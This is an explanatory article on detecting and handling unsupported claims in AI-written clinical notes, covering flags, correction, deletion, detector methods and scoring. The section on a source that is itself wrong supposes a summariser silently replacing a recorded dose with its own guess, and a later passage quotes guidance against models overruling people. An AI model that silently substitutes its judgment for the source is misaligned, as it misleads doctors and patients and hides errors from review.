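Silent correction takes none of the reader's time, which matters in a tool that clinics buy to save time. The time flags take depends on how many there are. In the invented case, the detector marks 43 claims in 1,000, or about one flag in every three notes of seven claims each. If checking a flag takes 20 seconds, the average is about 6 seconds a note. A long hospital summary with 60 claims would have two or three flags and take nearly a minute. Most doctors could probably manage that, but not the number of flags from a less precise detector or one that marks every loose paraphrase.

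A more serious problem is that readers ignore flags. When they do, the errors stay in the note, and a mediocre corrector would have done better. In the invented case, a clinic whose doctors fix only 30 percent of flagged errors would be left with about 33 errors, compared with 26 under silent correction. Defenders of flags can answer that the clinic should first find out why its doctors ignore them, since the likely causes are false alarms and bad placement. But if the doctors still ignore the flags after that, the clinic has good reason to let the system make at least some corrections itself.

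Some corrections, such as removing a repeated word, are too trivial to flag. It is harder to decide which others are trivial, because a small change can matter a lot. Changing 100 to 95 affects only a few characters, as did the artificial errors on which Cao's team trained their corrector. Even correcting a spelling can be risky, because a misspelt medicine could be a slip for either of two with similar names, such as hydralazine, for blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, for itching and anxiety. A better test than size is whether the change could alter what someone believes or does, as changing a name, a number, a cause or a "not" can.

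### Leaving the claim out

Deletion avoids the hardest part of correction, which is finding the right replacement. A system that only deletes a wrong dose can't substitute another wrong dose. Krishna and colleagues' corrector mostly deleted text, removing about nine words for every word it added.

Leaving claims out creates new omissions. If the system in the invented case deletes all 43 marked claims, only the 16 undetected errors remain, compared with 26 under silent correction, but the notes also lose 19 correct claims. Some of the 24 wrong claims were distorted versions of something true, as the losartan dose is, and deleting those leaves the true information missing. If half of them were like that, the notes would have 16 errors and 31 omissions. Counting an omission as equal to an error gives 47 problems, more than the 40 at the start. If an omission is only a third as bad, the total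 is about 26, the same as for silent correction. In the notes that Asgari's team reviewed, omissions were a little over a third as likely to be serious as hallucinations were, so neither deletion nor silent correction has a clear advantage on these numbers.

How much the system deletes matters too. If it removes only "50 mg", the note reads "Started losartan once daily", and a doctor will probably notice that the dose is missing. If it removes the whole sentence, nothing in the note shows that the patient started a new medicine. The allergy line is the best candidate for deletion, because it describes a check that nobody made. Without it, the next doctor isn't falsely reassured and may ask about allergies. But the first doctor was in the best position to ask, and a flag would have given them a reason to.

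A system can also leave out a claim and mark the gap with a message such as "dose not confirmed from the recording". The reader then knows what is missing and where to find it, and nobody can copy a wrong dose from the note. This is safer than a flag when people may act on the summary before anyone reviews it.

### Edits that the reader can see and undo

A visible edit combines a correction with a flag. Krishna and colleagues' tool shows the suspect words in red and the suggested replacement in green, and the user accepts or rejects the change. For the clinic note, the doctor would see 50 mg crossed out, 25 mg beside it and a link to the moment in the recording when they prescribe losartan. They could check the edit in a few seconds and accept it with one click.

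The designer still has to decide what happens if the doctor does nothing. If the system applies each edit unless someone rejects it, a doctor who ignores all the marks gets the same note as under silent correction, with about 26 errors per 1,000 claims. A doctor who checks half the edits and corrects the bad ones reduces that to about 21. On these assumptions, a visible edit applied by default is never less accurate than a silent one, and its only drawback is clutter. If the system waits for approval, a doctor who ignores the marks gets a note with all 40 errors per 1,000 claims.

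The calculation that seems to favour applying edits by default leaves out how a suggestion affects the reviewer. A doctor who sees 25 mg in green may assume it has been checked and accept it without listening to the recording. A plain flag on the dose would have made the doctor look up the answer. A suggestion saves time when it is right, but a wrong one may be harder to reject than the original error was to notice.

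A reasonable system could therefore silently make corrections that can't affect anyone's beliefs or decisions, and keep a log of them. If the source contains one clear answer, as it does for the reason for stopping lisinopril, the system could show an edit. For a dose, it should wait for the doctor to approve the edit, because a wrong edit applied by default could reach the pharmacy. If the source contains no answer, as with allergies, the system should flag the line without suggesting a correction.

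### When the source itself is wrong

So far the recording has contained the right answer. Suppose instead that the doctor meant to prescribe 25 mg of losartan but said "250 milligrams", well above the usual maximum of 100 mg a day. The summariser could repeat the 250, and a detector that relies on the recording would not flag it.

The summariser could also replace the dose with a more plausible one from its general knowledge, such as the usual starting dose of 50 mg. The note would look normal, so the doctor would have no reason to suspect a slip, and the patient would get twice the intended dose. Even if the summariser happened to choose 25 mg, a corrector that enforces agreement with the source would change it back to 250 mg. Microsoft advises developers to keep their source documents accurate and up to date, particularly in healthcare, but following that advice can't prevent a slip of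 the tongue.

The remaining option is to report what the source contains and flag it, as in "losartan 250 mg once daily, as recorded; above the usual maximum". The summary stays faithful to the recording, and the only person who knows the intended dose gets a reason to correct it. Unlike the other flags, this one warns about the source rather than the summariser, and its wording should make that clear. A doctor who sees an ordinary "unsupported" flag, checks the recording and hears "250 milligrams" will conclude that the flag was a false alarm.

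Researchers have disagreed for years about whether summarisers should add anything from general knowledge. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defends additions that are true and improve the summary, but notes the lack of consensus. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) measured how often such additions are true. They checked all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries of BBC news articles, first against the article and then against outside sources such as Wikipedia. Excluding a few items that distorted something in the article, 862 were not supported by it. Of these, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm.

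One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly and helpfully calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Silently deleting every detail the article didn't support would have removed slightly more true details than false ones. The proportion of unsupported details that are true would probably be lower elsewhere, because BART was trained on summaries that often contain facts missing from the article.

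To separate true additions from false ones, the researchers compared how likely a language model is to produce the item from the rest of the summary alone with how likely a model is to produce it when it also has the article. The article makes "Jean-Claude" much more likely because it mentions Juncker, though never his first name. If the article hardly changes the probability, the item is more likely to be an invention. The researchers gave both probabilities, and whether the item appears in the article, to a simple classifier, which compared each new item with the 20 most similar ones that people had already labelled. It separated true items from false ones with 91 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for checking only whether the item appears in the article.

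This works much better for public facts than for private ones. A language model can learn Juncker's first name from millions of documents, but it hasn't learned from them whether the woman in the clinic is allergic to penicillin. It may assign a high probability to "No known drug allergies" just because so many notes contain the phrase. General knowledge is enough to flag 250 mg as a strange dose of losartan, but not to correct it, because it can't show which dose this doctor intended.

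### What AI developers ask of their models

A summariser's developer may already have given it general instructions about when to act silently. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Honesty is one of the Model Spec's five central values. It includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

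The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a section on how models should use context such as files and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model facing something unclear, sensitive or costly should disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. OpenAI's example is an AI agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. Similarly, a summariser can write most of a medical note without asking anyone, but it should flag a changed dose that it could not confirm.

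The document warns equally against models that overrule people for their own good. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should instead raise considerations the person may have missed and let them decide. In the case of the doctor who said 250 mg, this favours reporting that dose with a flag over silently replacing it with a more sensible one.

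This guidance still allows silent correction, such as when a model rereads its draft and fixes a wrong date before answering. Few users would want to hear about that fix, since they asked for an accurate summary. The duty to speak up seems to begin when the model is unsure or a mistake would have serious consequences. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so a clinic can't rely on it in place of testing. A separate corrector that a vendor adds afterwards can also hide a change, even if the model flagged its uncertainty.

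Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's rules of action. A rule about asking before a high-stakes step is easier to turn into a test for a summariser than an emphasis on character is. A developer can give the model a recording with an implausible dose and see whether the note repeats it, changes it or points it out.

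## Detecting and locating claims the source does not support

A system has to find a wrong statement before it can flag, delete or silently correct it. In the clinic note, it has to compare "Started losartan 50 mg once daily" with the doctor's words, "putting you on losartan, 25 milligrams once a day". A person who sees the two lines side by side will spot the problem at once, but a program has to find the right line in the recording and then judge that two very similar phrases disagree. Researchers have several ways of doing this, and each tends to miss different errors.

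### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. To check a note, the system cuts the recording into short passages, pairs each passage with the sentence in question and keeps the best result:

score(sentence) = the highest P(passage implies sentence) over all passages

flag the sentence if score(sentence) < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The losartan sentence might score 0.2 against the passage in which the doctor prescribes losartan, and lower against every other passage, so the system flags it. The sentence about the cough might score 0.95 and pass. Each sentence gets only one score, so the flag covers the medicine's name and "once daily" as well as the dose.

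Missed errors typically occur in sentences that are almost right. The losartan sentence matches the recording except for one number, so a weak model may score it as supported. The formula also assumes that a single passage contains all the evidence. If the doctor names the medicine at one point and gives the dose two minutes later, neither passage alone implies the summary sentence, so the system flags it even when it is correct.

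Detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of sources. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors on 6,461 machine-written texts in which people had marked the unsupported words. When the source was a structured data record instead of prose, only about a quarter of the sentences flagged by AlignScore, one of the entailment-style models, contained errors. The researchers suspect that AlignScore was not trained on such records. Medical records contain many lists and tables, so a clinic could easily have the same problem.

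A related method works on single words. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, hide each word of the summary in turn, have a small language model represent what belongs in the gap, and look for the closest match among the words of the source:

score(word) = the highest similarity between the gap and any word in the source

flag the word if score(word) < 0.68

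The system can also show the reader the matching source word. On news summaries, the method found about 50 percent of the text in obvious additions but only 17 percent of the text in obvious contradictions, because the source usually contains wording similar to a contradiction. In one test, a summary said that a pharmacists' association urged laws it opposed, and the wrong word scored 0.79 because the surrounding words were so similar. The wrong dose in the clinic note is also a contradiction, but it is hard to predict whether the method would catch a wrong number. It did catch "twenty" employees where the source had "four to fifteen".

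### Questions about both texts

Another approach generates questions from the note and checks the answers against the recording. The program picks a phrase from the note, such as "50 mg", and writes a question that the phrase answers: "What dose of losartan did the doctor start?" A second model answers the question from the recording alone and gives "25 milligrams". Because the answers differ, the program flags "50 mg". This locates the error more precisely than a score for the whole sentence and supplies the probable right answer.

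This method can miss errors because the program writes its questions from a text that may be wrong. It might turn the lisinopril sentence into "Which medicine did the doctor stop because of raised blood pressure?" The answer from the recording is also "lisinopril", so the answers match and the program does not detect the false reason in the question.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues, in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, published in 2026, avoid this by making each question cover only one relation. Their program replaces everything else with "someone" or "something". The lisinopril sentence would become roughly these pairs:

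- What did someone stop? Lisinopril.
- Why did someone stop something? Because of raised blood pressure.

An entailment model then scores each pair against the source, and a pair counts as supported if it scores 0.5 or above. The first pair passes and the second fails, which isolates the wrong "because". The dose might be harder to isolate, since "losartan 50 mg" could stay together as a single answer. The summary's overall score is the share of pairs that are supported.

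People also find these pairs easier to judge than words in running text. Three annotators checked 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. In an earlier project, annotators who marked unsupported words in news summaries reached 0.35. Marking words is harder partly because the same words can be right in one role and wrong in another. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a summary in which an examination "failed to establish how he got the illness". The man did get the illness, but the examination was meant to find out why he died.

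Automatic checking of the pairs was less reliable. GPT-4o, the best model tested, had a balanced accuracy of 76 to 82 percent, depending on the type of text. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported pairs, so guessing gives 50 percent.) GPT-4o is now old, and a current model would probably do better.

### Small claims checked one at a time

A language model can rewrite the note as a list of small claims instead of questions. The losartan sentence becomes "The doctor started losartan", "The dose of losartan is 50 mg" and "The patient takes losartan once daily". For each claim, the system retrieves the source passages most likely to be relevant, and a model judges whether they support it. In this example, the source supports the first and last claims but not the dose. The Mount Sinai team used a similar method to count errors in hospital summaries.

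Retrieval makes the method practical for records too long to check all at once, but it can return the wrong evidence. If the summary wrongly gives the patient's current losartan dose as 50 mg, and the patient took that dose three years ago, the search may return the old prescription and the error will pass the check.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove the error. "Stopped lisinopril because of raised blood pressure" might become "The doctor stopped lisinopril" and "The patient had raised blood pressure", which are both true, but the false reason is lost. The detector can catch this error only if the splitter keeps the reason as a separate claim.

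It isn't clear that splitting is worth the trouble with a capable model. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, built a test set called FINAL, with 1,405 summaries and a plain description of each error. They compared methods by F1, a standard score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

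F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is low. Four large models from 2024 averaged an F1 of 0.55 when they split each summary into claims and 0.60 when they reasoned step by step about the whole summary. Most of that difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored nearly the same with both methods.

### A language model that quotes the wrong words

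The simplest method to set up is a prompt that gives a language model the source and the summary and asks it to copy out any words in the summary that the source doesn't support. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to reason in numbered steps and then list those words, leaving the list empty if there are none. For the clinic note, the list should contain "50 mg". A program then finds "50 mg" in the note and underlines it.

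In Huang and Lane's tests, models were better at marking the right words when they reasoned before answering. Average F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.50 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.30 to 0.44 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Qwen3-4B improved largely because it stopped marking correct text.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that recall is lower when a model first decides whether the summary contains any error and looks for the exact words only if it does. When the same model did both steps, average recall was 0.42, compared with 0.57 when the model searched for individual errors straight away. Asking for specific errors probably makes the model examine the text more thoroughly.

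A prompted model's general knowledge can make it miss unsupported claims. The errors that all four models in the FINAL tests missed most often were true statements that the source didn't contain. For instance, one source mentioned a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary added the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. To test whether knowledge was the cause, the researchers replaced such details with similar but false ones, and the models detected 88 percent of those. A model has no prior information about this patient's dose, but it may still check an ordinary number like 50 mg less closely than it would check 500 mg.

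Models also raised false alarms over omissions, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. The other common false alarms occurred when models failed to make a simple deduction from the source.

Developers can instead train a smaller model to label words as supported or unsupported. These detectors take little compute to run and work very well on text similar to their training data. One that Huang and Lane tested had an F1 of 0.84 on summaries from RAGTruth, the source of its training data, but 0.32 and 0.36 on two other sets of summaries. It had learned how often errors occurred in its training texts and marked errors at about the same rate in other texts. Another detector marked errors in nearly everything because 96 percent of its training examples contained them.

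Training a detector on more kinds of material helps. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a small model on a mixture of documents, program code and software output. Its F1 score on code was 0.60, compared with 0.17 for an older detector trained on ordinary documents. A clinic should still expect a detector trained on news to perform differently on clinic notes.

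### Signals from inside the summariser

Unlike the methods so far, which examine the finished note, others use traces of how the summariser produced it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detectors and the tests used to compare them, describes several such traces.

Word probability is the most direct. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and the system can record how unlikely the chosen word was:

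surprise(word) = −log P(word, given the source and the text so far)

If the summariser gave "50" a probability of 0.05, its surprise is 3.0 (using natural logarithms) and the system could flag it. If the probability was 0.6, which is quite plausible for such a common dose, the surprise is 0.5 and the system would not flag the dose. The measure also flags correct but rare words, such as an unusual surname.

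Repeated sampling looks for disagreement instead. The system has the summariser write the note ten times and groups the versions by meaning. If six give 50 mg and four give 25 mg, something is probably wrong with the dose. One measure of the disagreement is entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of versions with a particular meaning. A split of six to four gives 0.67 and full agreement gives 0. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten drafts cost ten times as much as one. Its blind spot is a consistent mistake. If all ten drafts contain 50 mg, the entropy is 0 and the wrong dose looks perfectly safe. Belikova and Rykov accordingly call consistency only an indirect proxy for support.

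Attention records which earlier words most influenced each new one. A detector can compare the influence of the recording with that of the text the summariser has already written. This might catch an invented allergy line, which might draw little on the recording, but it might miss the wrong dose, because the model could draw heavily on "25 milligrams" and still write "50". In Dong and colleagues' comparison, an attention-based detector had an F1 of 0.42 on news summaries, with 50 percent precision and 36 percent recall.

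Methods that use word probabilities or attention need access to the model's internals. A clinic that buys a finished product won't have this access, and often the vendor won't either. Some methods can instead read the internal activity of a second, open model that processes the same text, but then they measure a different model from the one that wrote the summary, and word probabilities generally have to come from the original summariser.

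### Asking the summariser about its doubts

A developer can also prompt the summariser to assess its own draft for uncertainty, preferably with the source provided. The model then returns a probability that a statement is right or a comment such as "dose unclear in the recording". This could be the most useful warning if the audio was muffled.

Self-evaluation can miss errors that the model made without any sign of doubt. If it misread 25 as 50 the first time, it may do so again when it checks. The wording of the question matters too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely it was that various details in summaries were true. For details that were true but missing from the source, the probabilities clustered near 1. A developer who wants to find unsupported claims therefore has to ask whether the source supports them, rather than whether they are true. Belikova and Rykov list self-evaluation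 among the established methods but give no accuracy figures for it, and it would be unwise to rely on it as the only detector.

### How accurate detectors are in 2026

Huang and Lane's collection contains 10,066 spans that people marked as unsupported in summaries, translations, biographies and other texts. GPT-5-mini, with a plain prompt and reasoning, flagged text that overlapped 7,542 of them, or 75 percent. A single shared word counts as an overlap, and the figure doesn't account for false alarms.

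The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, sort the 2,524 misses by cause. It attributed 64 percent of them to mistakes in the human labels. If that is right, the detector overlapped about 89 percent of the real errors. That figure is probably too high, because nobody checked the labels behind the 7,542 hits in the same way, and people didn't verify GPT-5.4's classifications. Most of the other misses were subtle, such as a statement slightly broader than the source allows.

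Human labels contain mistakes. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled consistent, they found errors in 128. Missed errors like these make a detector's correct flags look like false alarms.

GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.73 for picking out summary sentences with errors. But more than half of the summaries came from systems that predate today's language models, and 91 percent of those summaries contained an error, so a detector could do well by flagging nearly everything. On 745 summaries by newer models, GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.49.

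Dong and colleagues trained a detector with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When the detector failed during training, a larger model generated an analysis of the faulty step and a leading question, without giving away the answer. On RAGTruth's news summaries, people had also marked 70 percent of the text that the detector marked (precision), and the detector found 46 percent of the text that people had marked (recall). GPT-5 with a prompt had 25 percent precision and 68 percent recall. On these figures, a doctor using the small detector would miss more errors than one using GPT-5 but would spend much less time on false alarms.

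These results are somewhat encouraging for the wrong dose. Dong and colleagues regard a mismatched number as a simple matching problem that needs little reasoning. Short phrases with faulty logic were harder. The full method had an F1 of 0.56 on those, compared with 0.31 for a version trained without the larger model's guidance.

### When the text has only one error

Dong and colleagues found that texts with exactly one span marked as an error were often the hardest to check. Even their best detector averaged an F1 of 0.58 on these texts, because it kept flagging correct passages.

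Part of this follows from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a detector finds every error in a note and also raises one false alarm. If the note had four errors, precision is 4 out of 5 and F1 is 0.89. If the note had only one error, precision is 1 out of 2 and F1 falls to 0.67, although the detector again raised only one false alarm.

At the error rate that Asgari's team measured in clinical notes, most flawed notes would probably contain only one unsupported sentence. The clinic note, with its four errors, is in that respect an easier test than the notes a detector would usually check. As summarisers improve, single errors in otherwise correct text will become more typical, so a detector tested on error-filled summaries may perform worse in practice.

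### How disagreement about boundaries lowers scores

A detector can find an error and still score poorly because it marked slightly different words from the annotator. Suppose an annotator marks "50 mg" in "Started losartan 50 mg once daily". The table shows how four possible marks score under different rules. Exact match requires identical boundaries, and word overlap computes F1 over individual words. Containment, which Belikova and Rykov propose as an additional measure, accepts any mark that lies wholly inside the annotator's.

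| Words the detector marks | Exact match | Word overlap | Containment | Right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| losartan 50 mg | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole sentence | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Any of these marks would show a doctor where the error is, yet all but the first score 0 under at least one rule. Containment also has a flaw, because a detector that marks a single character inside each error gets a perfect score. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting containment together with a measure of overlap.

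People disagree about boundaries too. Belikova and Rykov took a set of answers that several annotators had marked independently and compared each person's marks with the majority view of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 for overlapping characters but only 0.29 for exact boundaries. In Huang and Lane's tests on the same collection, GPT-5-mini had a word-level F1 of 0.64. That score is much better than it looks, because a careful person gets about the same, though the two measures differ slightly and the texts were answers to questions, not summaries.

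When GPT-5-mini marked too much text around a real error, it included 23 extra words on average. In a clinic note, that could flag two or three correct sentences along with a wrong dose.

### Why scores do not carry over between benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a test together, not the detector alone. In their example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test counts characters, words, names or whole sentences.

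A detector's test results also depend on where the errors came from. Some tests use mistakes that summarisers made in ordinary operation. Others provoke mistakes, for instance by withholding a document the model needs, or insert false details by hand. A detector that does well on artificial errors may fail on natural ones, as Cao's corrector did. Tests also differ in what they count as an error, and some don't distinguish a contradiction from a harmless addition.

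The same detector can get very different scores on the same texts. LettuceDetect-large, a trained detector, has an F1 of 0.45 on RAGTruth's summaries in Dong and colleagues' comparison and 0.70 in Huang and Lane's, most likely because the scores are averaged differently. Huang and Lane appear to score each summary separately, so a detector gets a perfect score on a summary with no unsupported claims if it flags nothing, and most of the summaries have few or none. Dong and colleagues pool the marked text from all the summaries, so correctly flagging nothing in a summary does not raise the score. A vendor could honestly advertise either F1, but a buyer would learn more from the detector's precision and recall on a few hundred of the clinic's own notes.

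### Finding what the note leaves out

All the methods described so far start from words in the note, so none of them can detect that the dizziness is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that it hardly helps to give a language model the recording and the note and ask whether anything important is missing.

The researchers could not use clinicians' reference notes as an answer key, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from their transcripts. To create notes with known omissions, they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then removed one fact at a time. This gave them 298 notes with a known omission, which they compared with 202 notes that had added or altered content.

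One study tested eight versions of a model acting as judge and measured how often each version scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In practice a judge has only one note to score, and the results were worse under that condition. The two versions that caught the most omissions flagged 40 to 42 percent of the incomplete notes, but also 32 percent of the complete ones.

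Rewording the instructions, changing the form of the answer, taking eight votes and letting a program optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues think the open-ended question caused the failure, because an omission leaves nothing in the note for the model to compare with the transcript. This fits the false alarms in the FINAL tests, where models kept mentioning omissions they had not been asked about. A model can easily name something a note leaves out without being able to tell a seriously incomplete note from a good one.

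What partly restored detection was turning the open question into many closed ones. For the clinic visit, the procedure would go like this:

1. A model that sees only the transcript lists its facts, including "dizzy when standing up" and "dry cough every night".
2. Another step removes duplicates and facts the transcript doesn't support, and grades how important each remaining fact is.
3. For each fact, a model answers whether the note contains it. The cough is present and the dizziness is absent.
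4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

This procedure caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent, at about a tenth of the cost. For omissions graded critical, the procedure caught 39.7 percent and the single prompt 58.9 percent. However, the single prompt only gives the whole note a low score, while the longer procedure names the missing fact, which is far more useful to a doctor.

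Asking for a separate answer about each fact helped more than supplying the list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate answers makes omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and incomplete notes contained 92.9 percent.

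The system therefore warns the doctor about the dizziness only if the model grades it as critical, not if it grades it one level lower, as supporting information. Including supporting facts in the rule raised detection to 59 percent, but the rule then also flagged 36 percent of the complete notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the list of symptoms might omit the dizziness, but the plan includes "stand up slowly in view of dizziness". The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the longer procedure caught none. Some of these omissions may matter less, because a reader can still find the fact, though perhaps not under the heading where they expect it.

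A system meant to catch all four errors in the clinic note has to check the note against the transcript as well as the transcript's facts against the note. The longer procedure, which starts from the transcript's facts, scored 0.66 on added and altered content, while the best ordinary judge scored 0.94. No question in that procedure would cover the allergy line, for example, because no fact in the recording corresponds to it.

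The study's lead author works at Composo, which runs such judges in its own product, and the doctor who validated the procedure was a co-author. The doctor, who didn't know which method had given which verdict, sided with the longer procedure over the best ordinary judge on all ten notes where the two disagreed. The single prompt had given nearly every complete test note a perfect score, but on real notes from commercial products, it gave one to only 56 percent of those in which reviewers had found no fault. The original cut-off would have flagged almost half of these faultless notes, so the researchers had to set a new one before the prompt was usable.

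## Deciding how many flags to show and what to attach to each

Most sentences in an AI-written note are correct, so a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than real warnings. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 sentences and 15 are wrong, which is close to the rate Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes. If it catches 90 percent of the wrong sentences and flags 5 percent of the correct ones, it will flag an average of 13.5 real errors and 49 correct sentences, so its precision is about 21 percent. The notes in that study had about 29 sentences each, so a doctor would see nearly two flags per note, and almost four in five would be false.

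If 200 of the 1,000 sentences are wrong, the same detector flags 180 of them along with 40 correct sentences, so about 82 percent of its flags mark real errors.

The general formula needs three quantities: the base rate b, the detector's recall r, and its false alarm rate f, which is the share of correct sentences that it flags. Among N sentences, bN are wrong and the detector flags r × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N are correct and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of real errors flagged divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

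precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

| Wrong sentences per 1,000 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 15 | 13.5 | 49 | 21% |
| 120 | 108 | 44 | 71% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

When errors are rare, lowering the false alarm rate improves precision, the share of flags that are right, much more than raising recall does. With 15 wrong sentences in 1,000, perfect recall would raise precision only from 21 to 23 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent would raise it to 50 percent.

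*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that recall and the false alarm rate can carry over from one collection of texts to another, but precision can't. If nearly everything in a test set is wrong, even a broken detector will have near-perfect precision. The paper says this point is not new and credits Bar-Hillel with naming the error in reasoning in 1980. In practice, recall and the false alarm rate often change too when a detector is used on unfamiliar text.

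### Precision when real errors are rare

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Two experts had compared the reviews with the papers and found 20 false claims about them, a base rate of 1.7 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, caught all 20 but also flagged 376 sound reviews, so only 5 percent of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and raised 3 false alarms, so 85 percent of its flags were right. A detector can therefore flag rare errors with few false alarms, but only if it leaves nearly all correct text alone. The recall figures are rough because the test included only 20 errors.

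The same researchers trained a detector on reviews containing artificial errors. Its precision was 87 percent on a test set in which about half the reviews had such errors, and 7 percent on the real reviews. Precision fell mostly because errors were rarer in the real reviews, but the false alarm rate also rose, from roughly 13 to 22 percent.

Programs that check whether the references in a scientific paper are genuine have the same difficulty. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), GPT-5.1 caught 84 percent of the bad references but also flagged 41 percent of the valid ones. About 71 percent of its flags were right, because more than half the references in the test were bad. If only 2 percent had been bad, 24 of every 25 flags would have been false. When the model could search databases, it caught 97 percent of the bad references but flagged 48 percent of the valid ones, because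 it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

A combination of two checkers did much better. A program with fixed rules checked every reference and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. Together they caught 97 percent of the bad references and flagged 4 percent of the valid ones. If 2 percent of references were bad, about one flag in three would be right. Kim and colleagues regard this performance as an upper limit, since they developed the program alongside the test.

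A summariser could use a second check too. Suppose a slower, better detector rechecks only the 63 flagged sentences in the first example, keeps 90 percent of the real errors and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms. About 12 real errors and 5 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 21 to 71 percent, while recall falls from 90 to 81 percent. This works only if the second detector doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

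Some summarisers make so many errors that a mediocre detector would be good enough. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23 to 25 percent in summaries of clot-removal procedures on stroke patients. The most common errors were about which side the blood vessel was on and which vessel the doctors had reopened. At rates near these, most flags from the detector in the example would be right, but a hospital would do better to replace the summariser.

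### How GenAudit produces flags and evidence

GenAudit, the editing tool by Krishna and colleagues, is a useful example of a complete flagging system, from training data to the reader's screen. Its training data consists of Wikipedia articles with summaries that people had corrected. These editors removed or replaced whatever the article did not support, changing as little as possible, and linked each corrected sentence to the article sentences that supported it.

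In one training example, a summary of the actor Micheal Ward's career contains the sentence "His films include 'Blue Story' (2018) and 'The Old Guard' (2020)." The model receives this sentence, the article with its sentences numbered, and the earlier part of the summary, which is included to show who "his" refers to. The correct output is the number of the article sentence that mentions *Blue Story* and the revised sentence "His films include 'Blue Story'."

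A separate program, rather than the model, marks the words that may be wrong. It compares the original sentence with the model's revision and marks every word the model removed or replaced. In the clinic note, the model might revise "Started losartan 50 mg once daily" to "Started losartan 25 mg once daily", and the program would mark "50". If the model also changed "once daily" to "once a day", the program would mark "daily" too, although it is correct. The method therefore depends on the model making only necessary changes, which is why it matters that the editors in the training data did the same.

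The tool shows the source on the left and the summary with its suggested edits on the right. When the user points at a summary sentence, the tool highlights its evidence in the source. The user can also edit the text freely and run the check again.

Krishna and colleagues tested GenAudit on summaries that eight language models wrote of 90 documents. Two hired fact-checkers accepted or rejected its edits, then corrected the errors it had missed. About 4 percent of the words in the summaries were wrong. GenAudit marked 40 percent of those, and 95 percent of the words it marked were wrong. At these rates, if 40 of 1,000 words were wrong, it would mark about 17 words, including 16 of the wrong ones.

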